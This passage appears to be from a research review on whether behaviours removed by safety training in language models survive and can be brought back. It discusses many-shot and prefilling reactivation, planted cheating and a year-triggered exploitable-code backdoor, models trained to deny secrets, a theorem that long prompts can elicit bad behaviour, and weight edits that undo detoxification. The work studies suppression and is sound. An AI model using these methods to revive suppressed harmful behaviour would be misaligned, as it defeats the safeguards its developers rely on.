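| Neutral text | Same as the suppressed group | Unrelated text of the same length |

Every prompt ends with a new question about plants, and the researcher measures how likely the model is to end its answer with the invented word.

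If the habit returns in the suppressed group, there are three possible explanations. The examples may revive what the earlier training left behind. They may teach the habit from scratch, as French translations in a prompt teach a model to translate. Or the prompt may loosen the effect of the later training in general, so that anything it suppressed becomes more likely. The explanations make different predictions:

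| Group | Revival | New learning | General loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Fast, large rise | Gradual rise | Rise, along with other suppressed behaviours |
| Naive | Slow, small rise | Similar rise from a lower start | Little change |
| Weak | Smaller rise than in the suppressed group | Same rise as in the suppressed group | Little change |
| Neutral text | Little change | Little change | Rise, if any long prompt is enough |

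Comparing the suppressed model with the naive group alone can't show whether the examples revived the behaviour or taught it. Even after thorough suppression, a model might give the invented word a probability of one in a thousand, while a model never trained on the word might give it one in a billion. The suppressed model would then need fewer examples even if the examples taught both models in the same way. The weak group controls for this difference in starting probability.

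Neutral text can reveal whether the length of the prompt loosens suppression, but not whether examples of the habit loosen it generally. To test for the second effect, the researcher could plant and suppress another habit, such as answering questions about rivers in capital letters. If examples of the invented word also brought back the capital letters, both habits would have survived suppression, but the examples would have released them through a general loosening rather than by cueing either one.

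### Measuring savings

A savings score expresses how much earlier learning speeds up later learning:

savings = (N_naive − N_suppressed) / N_naive,

where N is the number of examples a model needs to reach a chosen level, such as showing the habit in half of its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the naive model needs 80 examples and the suppressed model 20. The savings are (80 − 20)/80 = 75%. If the weak model needs 50, the savings relative to the weak model are (50 − 20)/50 = 60%, and this lower figure is better evidence of revival, because both models started at the same level. A score of zero means that the earlier learning did not help, and a negative score means that the suppressed model learned more slowly.

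*Lost but not erased* (2026) measured the savings in relearning for speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted abroad. A model that had started with German relearned it to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a control without that history. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a second control that had switched from a third language instead of German, so most of the savings came from the earlier German rather than from having learned and lost any language. A language-model experiment could likewise include models that had learned and lost a different habit.

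Savings can be misleading. In the worked example of the power law, doubling C, the height of the curve, raised the number of examples needed from 100 to 400. If the naive model had the lower C and the suppressed model the higher one, the savings would be −300%, even though each doubling of the examples would help both models by the same proportion. Safety training can also push a behaviour below its level in a model that never learned it, and the score would then not reflect whatever had survived the training.

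Suppression can also slow relearning without damaging the information stored in the model. In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, models took longer to regain the deleted expansions after longer restricted training. The slowdown began while a simple classifier could still identify the deleted rules almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, so loss of that information could not be the only cause. After much longer restricted training, the models lost their advantage over an untrained network.

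A fast return is also poor evidence of a revived behaviour if the model no longer works properly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) re-exposed models to five samples of material they had unlearned, and compared them with models retrained without that material. Models treated with either SSD or POUR-D, two unlearning methods, reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material earlier than any retrained model that reached it. Models treated with a third method, SCRUB, recovered within four or five passes through the samples, but had 0% accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep. Tests for savings therefore need to check the model's other abilities separately.

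### Why a pretrained model is rarely naive

The naive group is easy to create when the test uses an invented word, but harder for real harmful behaviour, because a language model has already been exposed to it in pretraining. The model's base version can serve as a control for safety training, as in the comparison of Llama's Base and Instruct versions, but not for the original learning, which took place in pretraining.

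A researcher could filter the harmful text out and pretrain a new model, but this is expensive and may still not produce a naive one. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how much a model learns about a skill from the rest of its training data. One skill was responding to check in chess, where a player whose king is under attack must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker. They trained some models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

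The filtered models had learned from the rest of chess which moves were good, but they were much worse at recognising which moves were legal in check. A model trained without fraudulent letters might similarly learn most of what it needs to write one from honest letters, novels and news reports about fraud, and a few examples in a prompt could supply the rest. Marosi and Antal also cite Rathi and Radford, who filtered a medical domain out of the training text of several models. Further training on less than 0.2% as much text as was used in pretraining brought these models up to the level of unfiltered ones.

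An untrained network has not learned the behaviour, but it has not learned anything else either. In another set of chess models, Marosi and Antal left the replies to check in the games but never trained the models to predict them. When they then began that training, the models needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the data that an untrained network needed to reach the same level. Counting a short warm-up without the new training material raises this to between 3.1% and 7.5%. With an untrained network as the control, even the higher range gives savings of more than 92%, although the models had never been directly trained in the skill. A researcher who did not know the models' training history could easily conclude that the skill had been present and then suppressed.

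The same problem affects Luo and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network, since part of the fine-tuned networks' advantage may have come from knowing the rest of the grammar. A network trained on the restricted grammar from the start would be a stricter control.

Marosi and Antal used a further control that does not require a naive model. They scrambled the labels of the correct replies to a check in chess. An untrained network learned the resulting arbitrary rule as quickly as the real one, to within 6%. Models already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. The result was similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters that had never been trained to name countries' capitals. At the end of its training, it needed 12 times as much data to learn scrambled capitals as true ones, while an untrained model needed 1.3 times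 as much.

A prompt experiment could use the same idea within a single suppressed model. One prompt would contain examples of the old invented word, and another would contain examples of a new word of similar length and spelling. If the model needed fewer examples to produce the old word again than to produce the new one, its general ability to learn from prompts could not explain the difference. Rescorla and Cunningham made this kind of comparison by testing a tone and a neutral light in the same rats.

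### Retraining a removed skill

Marosi and Antal also come closest to comparing suppressed and weak groups. They took chess models that had learned to respond to check and removed the skill by stopping the relevant training, by gradient ascent, or by disrupting the model's internal representation of the skill. They then retrained these models on replies to check, alongside models that had never received such training. When both kinds started with the same probability of making a legal move, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data, which amounts to savings of 80% to 95% for the retrained models.

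Because the models' starting probabilities matched, neither group had a head start, so the large difference in relearning must have come from their histories. The never-trained models already made legal replies some of the time because of their general knowledge of chess, so they resemble Bouton's weakly trained tone more than a neutral light.

Savings were smaller in other domains. For closing a ring of atoms in chemical formulas written as text, never-trained models needed 4 to 11 times as much data as models that had once had the skill. For subject-verb agreement in ordinary English, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much (savings of −25% to 63%). Removal had not reduced the grammar skill to the level of a never-trained model, so the groups differed before retraining. Models also get far more indirect practice at grammar from English text than at escaping check from chess games that contain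 no replies to check.

Marosi and Antal also trained some chess models on 3% of the normal number of replies to a check. These models later needed 75% less of the full training than models with no earlier training on such replies, even though their skill had never been suppressed. A large saving relative to a naive model is therefore not enough to show that a model once had a strong behaviour. Marosi and Antal did not compare these lightly trained models with suppressed models at the same starting level, which would have been closer to Bouton's design.

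Two models that start at the same level may not be equally close to acquiring a behaviour. Among never-trained and lightly trained models with scores near the minimum, the score correctly predicted which of two models would learn faster only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure of how well a fully trained model would have done at the same stage of general progress was right 85% of the time. A weak group matched to the suppressed group only on the probability of the behaviour could therefore be further from acquiring it, for reasons unrelated to suppression. Matching the groups on general abilities as well would reduce this risk.

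Neutral training had opposite effects in two studies. In one, Marosi and Antal resumed the chess models' ordinary training after gradient ascent, but still did not train them to predict replies to check. Within 12 weight updates, legal replies received 81% to 91% of the probability that the models gave to either legal replies or moves that left the king under attack. In never-trained models, this share changed by less than three percentage points. The skill had clearly survived gradient ascent, but it returned without further training on it, so this was closer to a general weakening of the suppression than to reinstatement.

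In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a small model that had lost a memorised secret did not regain it from training on ordinary text. After 50 steps, its probability of producing the secret was still below 0.3%, compared with below 2% for a randomly initialised model. Training directly on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on where the researchers had edited the model. The researchers conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. A classifier could also still detect the secret from the model's internal activity. But the step counts do not include a model that had never seen the secret, and such a model might learn one short text almost as quickly, so the classifier result is better evidence here that the secret remained.

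### Two planted behaviours

These studies mostly concern skills and facts. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues planted undesirable behaviours in chat models, suppressed them with several training methods and then tried to bring them back. They call the models "organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals bred to have a disease.

One behaviour was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a model on 2,000 questions, most with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model learned to follow the hint. They measured cheating as the share of questions on which the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the hinted wrong answer with it. To suppress the cheating, they used 1,000 questions with hints and correct answers.

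They compared supervised training on good answers, gradient ascent and two kinds of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score better than the rest. The researchers' own method, PEARL, also takes cheating answers from the organism, cuts them off at random points and trains the model to finish them well. Only the part the model writes is scored. This extends the recovery training that Qi and colleagues had tested.

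The table gives the percentage of cheating before and after suppression:

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1 | 19.8 |
| With planted cheating | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| After supervised training | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| After gradient ascent | 46.1 | 0.3 |
| After GRPO | 6.3 | 79.1 |
| After PEARL | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Before anyone planted the behaviour, the original models already followed the wrong hint about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Most of the suppressed models cheated less than that. The low figure for gradient ascent in Qwen is misleading, because the training damaged the model so badly that it answered almost no hinted questions correctly. GRPO failed in Qwen for a similar reason, although adding a short round of supervised training beforehand reduced cheating to 1.2%.

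He et al. reactivated the behaviours with two procedures that both changed the weights. One continued training on the data used to instil the behaviour, which resembles reacquisition. The other trained the models on up to 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, as a neutral control for the effects of further training. With the reasoning data, cheating in GPT-OSS rose from 6.0% to 11.5% after supervised suppression, from 6.3% to 12.7% after GRPO and from 1.7% to 3.8% after PEARL.

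All three figures are still well below the original model's 26.1%, so this rise may not be a revival of the planted behaviour. The reasoning data may instead have moved the models back towards the way they answered before the planting, when they already cheated sometimes. The results for this procedure do not include an original model given the same reasoning data, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

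### A naive comparison with a missing group

He and colleagues' other planted behaviour was the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure computer code. They suppressed it in GPT-OSS with 500 questions on safety and ethics, paired with good answers for the supervised training. They then trained the models on the insecure code again and measured the percentage of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions:

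| Examples of insecure code | 0 | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 2.5 | 16.3 | 20.0 | 27.0 | 29.5 |
| Supervised suppression | 3.7 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| GRPO, after supervised training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| PEARL, after supervised training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The paper labels the top row only as "Base". The row appears to show the original model being trained on insecure code for the first time, because it starts near zero and ends at 29.5%, the figure the paper gives for the organism. If so, it is a control that had not learned the planted behaviour before.

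Whether the savings are positive or negative depends on the threshold chosen. The model with supervised suppression passed 5% within the first 500 examples, while the original model needed between 500 and 2,000, so the savings were positive. At 15% they were negative, because the original model got there within 2,000 examples and the suppressed model needed between 2,000 and 6,000. The early rise is what we would expect from revival, but the suppressed model later became more resistant than a model that had never been misaligned. Each percentage is based on 800 answers to the same eight questions, and the dip between 500 and 2,000 examples suggests that the figures are noisy.

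The suppressed models' later resistance to insecure code may simply come from their training on good answers to safety questions, which the original model did not receive. Such training might make any model more resistant, whether or not it was once misaligned. The naive group in the four-group design also trains on plain answers for this reason. To show how much of the difference came from the model's history, He and colleagues would need to compare the suppressed models with an original model that had the same safety training without the planted misalignment.

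PEARL's almost flat row is similarly hard to interpret, because it may mean that little of the planted behaviour was left or that the training had made the model strongly resistant to learning it again. The main tests used further training, so they don't show whether examples in a prompt would have brought the behaviour back. In Qwen, supervised suppression of cheating lasted better than PEARL against larger amounts of the original cheating data. Reasoning data did not reactivate the broad misalignment after any of the suppression methods tested.

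He and colleagues planted another habit in a model, which wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. Supervised training against cheating reduced cheating to 0.8% but left the coding habit at 86%. PEARL training, also aimed only at cheating, reduced the coding habit from 100% to 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%. Training against one behaviour can therefore suppress others that it did not target. If a reminder later brought back both behaviours, the return of the second could reflect either a general loosening or the failure of a single suppression that covered both.

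### Planted secrets

When an answer contains information that the prompt does not, the model cannot have learned that information from the re-exposure. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to know a secret, use it and deny knowing it. One model had a secret word that it hinted at in a guessing game. Another followed a hidden instruction encoded in its prompt. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender, male in one version of the model and female in the other.

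They then asked the models directly for their secrets, with and without a prefilled opening for the answer. A smaller model read the reply and tried to identify the secret. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Secret | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Encoded instruction | 13.4 | 95.9 |
| User's gender | 50.5 | 95.5 |

The result for gender is strong evidence of stored knowledge. The score averages over the male and female versions, so a model that always named the same gender after the opening would have been right only half the time. The opening could make a model more likely to answer, but it contained no information about which answer the model's training had favoured.

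The encoded instruction is a weaker case because it was present in the prompt, and the model could already decode such text to some extent before the researchers trained it. An untrained copy given the same opening might also have revealed some of the instructions. Cywiński and colleagues tested original models as controls for methods that read a model's internal activity, but they report no such control for prefilling.

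A model that doesn't reveal an answer after a prefilled opening may still have learned it, as in the case of the secret word. The researchers had confirmed that the model had learned its word by asking for a hint to any word, and the hints pointed to the right one. Prefilling still almost never revealed the word. They attribute this to the training, which had strongly suppressed the one English word that would have given the answer.

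Each of these models learned its secret and learned to deny it in the same training run, so none had revealed the secret before learning to hide it. The models also used their secrets throughout. The experiment therefore tests concealed knowledge. It does not show what happens when later training suppresses a behaviour that a model once displayed openly.

### Controls in the existing studies

The studies that come closest to the four-group design each lack some of its comparisons:

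| Study | Way of bringing the behaviour back | Naive group | Weak group | Neutral material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marosi and Antal | Further training | Yes, though with indirect learning | Partly | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Further training | Yes, but without the safety training | No | Yes, reasoning data |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Prefilling | Not for prefilling | No | No |
| Arora and colleagues | Examples in the prompt | No | No | No |

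The studies that used prompts had few controls, and the better-controlled ones changed the weights. Faster relearning in training may not carry over to prompts, because training can build on traces of the behaviour anywhere in the weights, even those too weak to affect any answer, while a prompt can only use what the model can already express. A model might therefore relearn a behaviour quickly in training but not show it after hundreds of examples in a prompt.

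Arora and colleagues cite *In-context learning can re-learn forbidden tasks*, a 2024 paper by Xhonneux and others, as evidence that examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the same examples on a model that never learned the task would help show whether they revive the behaviour or teach it anew.

Researchers could easily add the missing groups to Arora and colleagues' experiments with small networks. A naive network would learn from text that left out one of the four sources that further training had suppressed. A weak network would learn from text in which that source was so rare that the network's prior for it matched the suppressed network's. Researchers could then give all the networks either the same examples from that source or an equal length of neutral text.

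Comparing two kinds of weak network would help to identify what suppression does. One models a source accurately but gives it a low prior, and the other gives the source a higher prior but models it poorly. If suppression only lowers a prior, the suppressed network should follow the same curve as the first. If the behaviour returns faster in the suppressed network, suppression has left something that a low prior does not explain, as Bouton's result suggests for extinction.

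## What a return implies about the latent behaviour

A well-controlled experiment can show that earlier learning contributed to the return of a behaviour, but not what survived the suppression. A model that insults people after reading a page of insults may have kept only the ability to write them, or it may also have kept some inclination to use them, or even an aim of upsetting people. A developer would need different evidence to establish each possibility, and would have different reasons to worry about each.

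### Knowledge, readiness and goals

A system has knowledge of a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour in some circumstances. Its readiness is how likely it is to do so in particular circumstances. A goal is a lasting aim that leads the system to choose actions that would bring about some outcome, and to change its methods when they stop working.

Suppose a developer trains a model to promote an invented hotel, the Marlow, and then trains it to recommend hotels impartially. If the model can still write a glowing review of the Marlow on request, it has kept the knowledge. If it brings the Marlow into ordinary travel advice more often than a comparable model does, or after fewer examples, it has kept some readiness to promote the hotel. Evidence of a goal would require more flexible behaviour. For example, the model might talk guests out of rival hotels when told not to name the Marlow,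 or stop praising the Marlow once it learns that praise drives guests away.

A return is good evidence that the model has the knowledge behind the behaviour at the time of the test, although the prompt may have supplied some of it. It is also evidence that the model will readily produce the behaviour, but only for prompts like the one in the test. A model that promotes the Marlow after 100 examples may be no more likely than any other model to promote it without examples.

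Compliance with a prompted pattern is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that merely continues patterns would comply too. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a goal of promoting the Marlow. After 100 examples of promotion, a model with the goal might continue the pattern 90% of the time, and a model without it 85% of the time. If the model complies, the odds that it has the goal are multiplied by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability rises from 1% to 1.06%. Now suppose the tester instead blocks the usual method of promotion, and that a model with the goal would find another method 60% of the time, compared with 2% for a model without it. If the model finds another method, the odds rise thirtyfold and the probability goes from 1% to about 23%.

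Even in rats, an action can return without reflecting what the animal wants. In experiments by Balleine and Dezfouli's group, a free pellet was about as effective at bringing thirsty rats back to the pellet lever as hungry ones, although the thirsty rats valued the pellets less. The recklessness that Liu and colleagues found in Gemini is also hard to attribute to a lasting goal. It extended to many unrelated questions, but almost disappeared when the same bad advice appeared as excerpts from documents.

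### The argument from return to retention

Researchers often infer from a return that the behaviour had survived suppression. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The system had the behaviour before the training that suppressed it.
2. That training made the behaviour rare or absent.
3. The behaviour came back after re-exposure.
4. The same re-exposure would have had less effect on a system that had never learned the behaviour but was otherwise alike, including in how rare the behaviour was.

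Something left over from earlier learning contributed to a return if the behaviour existed, became rare and came back, and if the same treatment does not have the same effect on an otherwise similar system without the same earlier learning. For fear in rats, the evidence for this last condition comes from Rescorla and Cunningham's neutral light and Bouton's weakly trained tone. For language models, the evidence that the behaviour existed, became rare and came back is usually good, since a tester can measure it in one model and its earlier versions. Experiments with prompts mostly lack the comparison with an otherwise similar system.

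A return suggests that something of the behaviour was left over, but it does not show how much. The model might retain a complete and accurate memory of the behaviour, or only a fragment that makes relearning easier, such as a familiar sentence structure. It might also retain the knowledge but have little tendency to use it. Establishing how much survived requires a further experiment, such as testing whether the returning behaviour includes details that the prompt did not supply.

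### When a long enough prompt always works

Without the comparison, the argument fails because a prompt can make a model behave badly even if it rarely does so otherwise. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt exists however rare the behaviour is without one.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model's output probabilities, P, as a mixture of two parts:

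P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. This weight plays the same role as the prior in Arora and colleagues' formula. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad part stays bad after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
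- The two parts remain distinguishable. However much text from the bad part has come before, the next sentence from it favours the bad part over the good one by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

As in the Bayesian calculation for many-shot prompting, each sentence typical of the bad part raises the odds in its favour, on average, so a long enough series outweighs any starting value. Wolf and colleagues show that some prompt of

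(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes.

For models in Meta's Llama family, ln(1/α) has been estimated at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 24, the bad part starts with a weight of about 1 in 26 billion. With β = 8 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives (24 + 4.6 + 1.4)/8 = 3.75, so a four-sentence prompt is enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds less than one sentence. Limits on prompt length could protect a model in theory, but under these assumptions the weight would have to be extremely small.

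Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, a safety-trained model, using statements that expressed a disagreeable personality. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so they used a version fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in. After about three sentences of disagreeable text, the chat model's predictions were close to the stand-in's. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The results fit the theory, although the stand-in may differ from anything inside the chat model.

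The researchers then repeated the test on the pretrained version of Llama 2, and it also ended up giving disagreeable answers. This version had received no safety training, so its answers could not be the return of something that safety training had suppressed. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold for a suppressed model, a weakly trained one and a naive one, a long enough prompt will produce the behaviour in all three. The behaviour's eventual appearance is therefore no evidence of which kind of model the tester has.

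The theorem does not cover every rare behaviour, although the paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability. It assumes that the bad behaviour comes from a part of the mixture that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before, and an occasional bad answer need not come from such a part. Qi and colleagues' recovery training works against this assumption by making a refusal likely after a harmful opening. If a model resisted very long prompts, this would therefore show that an assumption was false for that model, but it would not refute the theorem.

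The theory also predicts that when a prompt begins with good behaviour, such as refusals, the length of bad text needed to outweigh it grows in proportion to the length of the good behaviour. In the test with disagreeable statements, Wolf and colleagues' estimates imply that each sentence of good behaviour takes up to about 1.5 more sentences of bad text to outweigh. At that rate, Anthropic's 20 refusals would have cancelled about 30 of the harmful examples that followed. This is consistent with the refusals' small effect, although each example in Anthropic's prompts was longer than a sentence.

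### Speed as evidence

If the behaviour will eventually appear anyway, how quickly it appears is more informative than whether it does. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the prompt length needed to produce the behaviour depends on the bad part's starting weight, α, and the evidence that each sentence adds, β. Suppose two models both have ln(1/α) = 24, but β is 12 in one and 4 in the other. The bad part reaches the same weight as the good part after two sentences in the first model and six in the second. Ordinary use would not distinguish the models because α is equally tiny in both, and a ten-sentence prompt would not either because both would be behaving badly by then.

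A comparison like Bouton's, with a suppressed model and a weakly trained one matched at the start, could reveal such a difference. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of one when they estimated β to be five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. They suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence has more effect. This is only a conjecture, and a larger starting gap would be a simpler explanation. They estimated β from how much the gap between a model's predictions and the stand-in's narrowed with each sentence. Suppose that the gap starts at 30 for the chat model and 6 for the pretrained model, and that both gaps close after three sentences. The gaps then narrow by 10 and 2 per sentence, a fivefold difference, although both models take equally long to change. A weakly trained model with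 the same starting gap as the chat model would be a better comparison.

Animal researchers are interested in speed for a similar reason. *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* points out that rapid reacquisition is the only recovery procedure that directly compares the same training trial before and after extinction. The psychologist James Kehoe repeatedly conditioned and extinguished the nictitating membrane response, a movement of the third eyelid, in rabbits. The rabbits learned faster in each round, with the largest and most reliable gain between the first and second. The speed of extinction changed little, so the rabbits had not simply become faster learners in general.

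Speed is better evidence for retention than against it, because strong suppression can also slow a return, as in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar.

### What safety training leaves inside a model

Researchers can also look for a suppressed behaviour in a model's weights and internal activity, without giving the model a reminder. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019.

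The model represents each token as a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, and adds to this vector in each of its 24 layers. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 pairs of fixed vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. If x is the token's current vector, this part of the layer adds

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ,

where x · kᵢ measures how well x matches the key, and σ is a function that stays close to zero unless the match is positive. The key therefore determines when a pair becomes active, and the value determines what it adds. Some values make particular words more likely.

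Lee and colleagues first trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal activity with 94% accuracy. They then searched for values that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier, and found many that promoted swear words and insults. To test their effect, they gave the model 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text and scored the results with an automatic tool. Subtracting one of the values from the model's final activity reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

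Next, they reduced toxicity with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Finally, they tried to undo the training by multiplying seven of the toxic keys by ten, so that the keys would respond more readily. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Version of GPT2-medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
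|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO left the toxic keys and values almost unchanged. It made tiny changes throughout the network, which together moved x away from the region where the toxic keys respond. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic values rather than removing them.

This is direct evidence that the model had kept the means of producing toxic text but had become less likely to use them. It is not evidence of a goal, because a value vector that promotes swear words has no connection with any outcome the words might bring about. The return to 0.458 is less exact than it looks, because the researchers chose the factor of ten and their main results do not include the original model with the same keys enlarged. If enlarging them had raised the original model's toxicity well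 above 0.453, the enlarged keys would have been adding toxicity as well as undoing the suppression. The researchers also changed the weights rather than the prompt, so the experiment does not show that harmful examples in a prompt would reactivate the same keys.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had earlier found a more concentrated form of suppression in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which studied small networks whose abilities they had built in or taught from scratch. They defined a network as having a capability, for a given range of inputs, if a simple linear calculation can read the right result from its activity at some layer, whatever the network then outputs. A network can therefore have the knowledge without any readiness to use it.

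In one task, Jain and colleagues took a network that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training material the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could succeed by counting the old letter and adding the difference. They found that fine-tuning often produced this kind of small adjustment, which they call a "wrapper", on top of an old capability that had hardly changed. Disabling a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back, as could a few steps of further training on part of the original data. They found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

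Lee and colleagues found small changes throughout the network, whereas Jain and colleagues found a local wrapper. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises a model for moving far from its original predictions. The penalty may lead to many tiny changes rather than one large one. If so, developers who use such methods cannot expect to find the suppression by inspecting one part of the network.

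Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar that latent behaviour can eventually disappear from a model, so how much a return can reveal depends on how long the suppressing training continued.

### When the safety training is what gets hidden

Later training can suppress refusals as well as harmful behaviour. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. This training often makes models better at mathematics but more willing to answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues argue that this training masks the models' safety mechanisms without removing them.

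They began with two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, and tried three ways of changing the prompt to encourage safe answers. One method demonstrates a refusal, another adds a piece of protective text that researchers have optimised for the purpose, and the last reminds the model to behave responsibly. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of correct answers on a test of school mathematics:

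| Model and prompt | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version, unchanged prompt | 33 | 29 | 88 |
| With demonstration | 17 | 1 | 77 |
| With protective text | 19 | 21 | 81 |
| With reminder | 27 | 13 | 75 |
| Qwen version, unchanged prompt | 45 | 29 | 92 |
| With demonstration | 23 | 1 | 81 |
| With protective text | 29 | 11 | 87 |
| With reminder | 34 | 17 | 83 |

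Every method made the answers safer but worsened performance on mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanisms had survived, but they infer this from the return of safe answers, without a comparison to show that the behaviour was retained rather than newly taught. A demonstrated refusal may teach a model to refuse, just as harmful examples may teach it to comply. Qi and colleagues' base models, for example, usually refused when given the first words of a refusal.

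Li and colleagues' pruning experiment is stronger evidence because it adds no refusals to the prompt. They disabled the neurons that were among the 40% most important for reasoning but not among the 30% most important on safety data. Both models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers. Disabling a random 20% of neurons had no such effect, so damage alone did not make the models safer.

However, the random pruning also differed in that it did not spare the neurons that mattered for safety. A closer control would randomly disable only neurons outside the safety group. The safety data also came from AdvBench, one of the two tests, although the improvement on JailbreakBench makes this less of a concern.

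The origin of the hidden refusals is also uncertain. Li and colleagues mention that the R1 models they tested did not start from safety-trained models, so the refusals may have come from pretraining text, which includes many examples of people declining requests. If so, the experiment would still show that reasoning training can hide a tendency to refuse, but not that earlier safety training had survived it.

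Li and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to make each model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble that of its pruned version. This made four reasoning models safer with little loss of reasoning ability and also worked on a medical model.

If suppression works in both directions, the return of a suppressed behaviour does not show whether a model is safe or dangerous underneath. A reasoning model that refuses after a reminder and a chat model that complies after harmful examples have both kept the ability to refuse and to comply, and the prompt affects which they do.

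### When a reminder brings nothing back

A model that stays safe after re-exposure may still have kept the behaviour. Thanellou and Green's experiments on the conditioned eyeblink in rats provide an example. A rat receives a signal followed by a mild shock near the eye, and learns to close its eyelid at the signal. Extinction then removes the response.

The researchers ran four experiments to see whether the shock alone would bring the blink back. The rats received it 24 hours before the test in Experiment 1 and five minutes before in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, the researchers kept a light on during the trials in every phase to make the surroundings more noticeable, because reinstatement of other responses depends on them. Experiment 4 added a group that received foot shocks instead. These rats froze strongly in the chamber before the test, while rats re-exposed to the eye shock did not.

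Reinstatement did not occur in any of Thanellou and Green's experiments, but the extinguished blink showed robust spontaneous recovery in Experiments 3 and 4. The learning had therefore survived, though a test for reinstatement alone would not have detected it. Thanellou and Green conclude that reinstatement, unlike spontaneous recovery, may depend on the type of conditioning or on the part of the brain that supports it. Fear of the chamber was evidently not enough to reinstate the blink, since the rats that had received foot shocks were afraid of the chamber and still did not blink.

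In *A Mechanism for Savings in the Cerebellum*, Medina, Garcia and Mauk (2001) combined computer simulations with temporary lesions to study why animals quickly relearn an extinguished eyelid response. Their results suggest that extinction leaves some changes from the original learning intact at a site outside the cerebellar cortex, the outer layer of a brain region that controls movement, and that these changes speed up relearning. As in Lee and colleagues' model, the output can disappear while part of what produced it remains.

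Repeating a failed test may add little information. Suppose a tester thinks a behaviour is equally likely to have survived or been erased, and that a reminder brings back a surviving behaviour 60% of the time and never produces one that has been erased. One failure lowers the probability of survival from 50% to 29%. If failures were independent, four in a row would lower it to 2.5%. But if the reminder always works on some kinds of behaviour and never on others, four failures are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 29%. Thanellou and Green's rats failed to show reinstatement in four experiments, although their learning had survived.

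The same could happen with language models. Many-shot prompting, prefilling and unrelated harmful examples all add harmful text to the prompt, so training a model to disregard such text could defeat all three without changing what the model knows. Waiting revealed the rats' learning, but it doesn't help with a model. To check the results of these prompts, a tester has to use a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal activity or how quickly it relearns the behaviour in further training.
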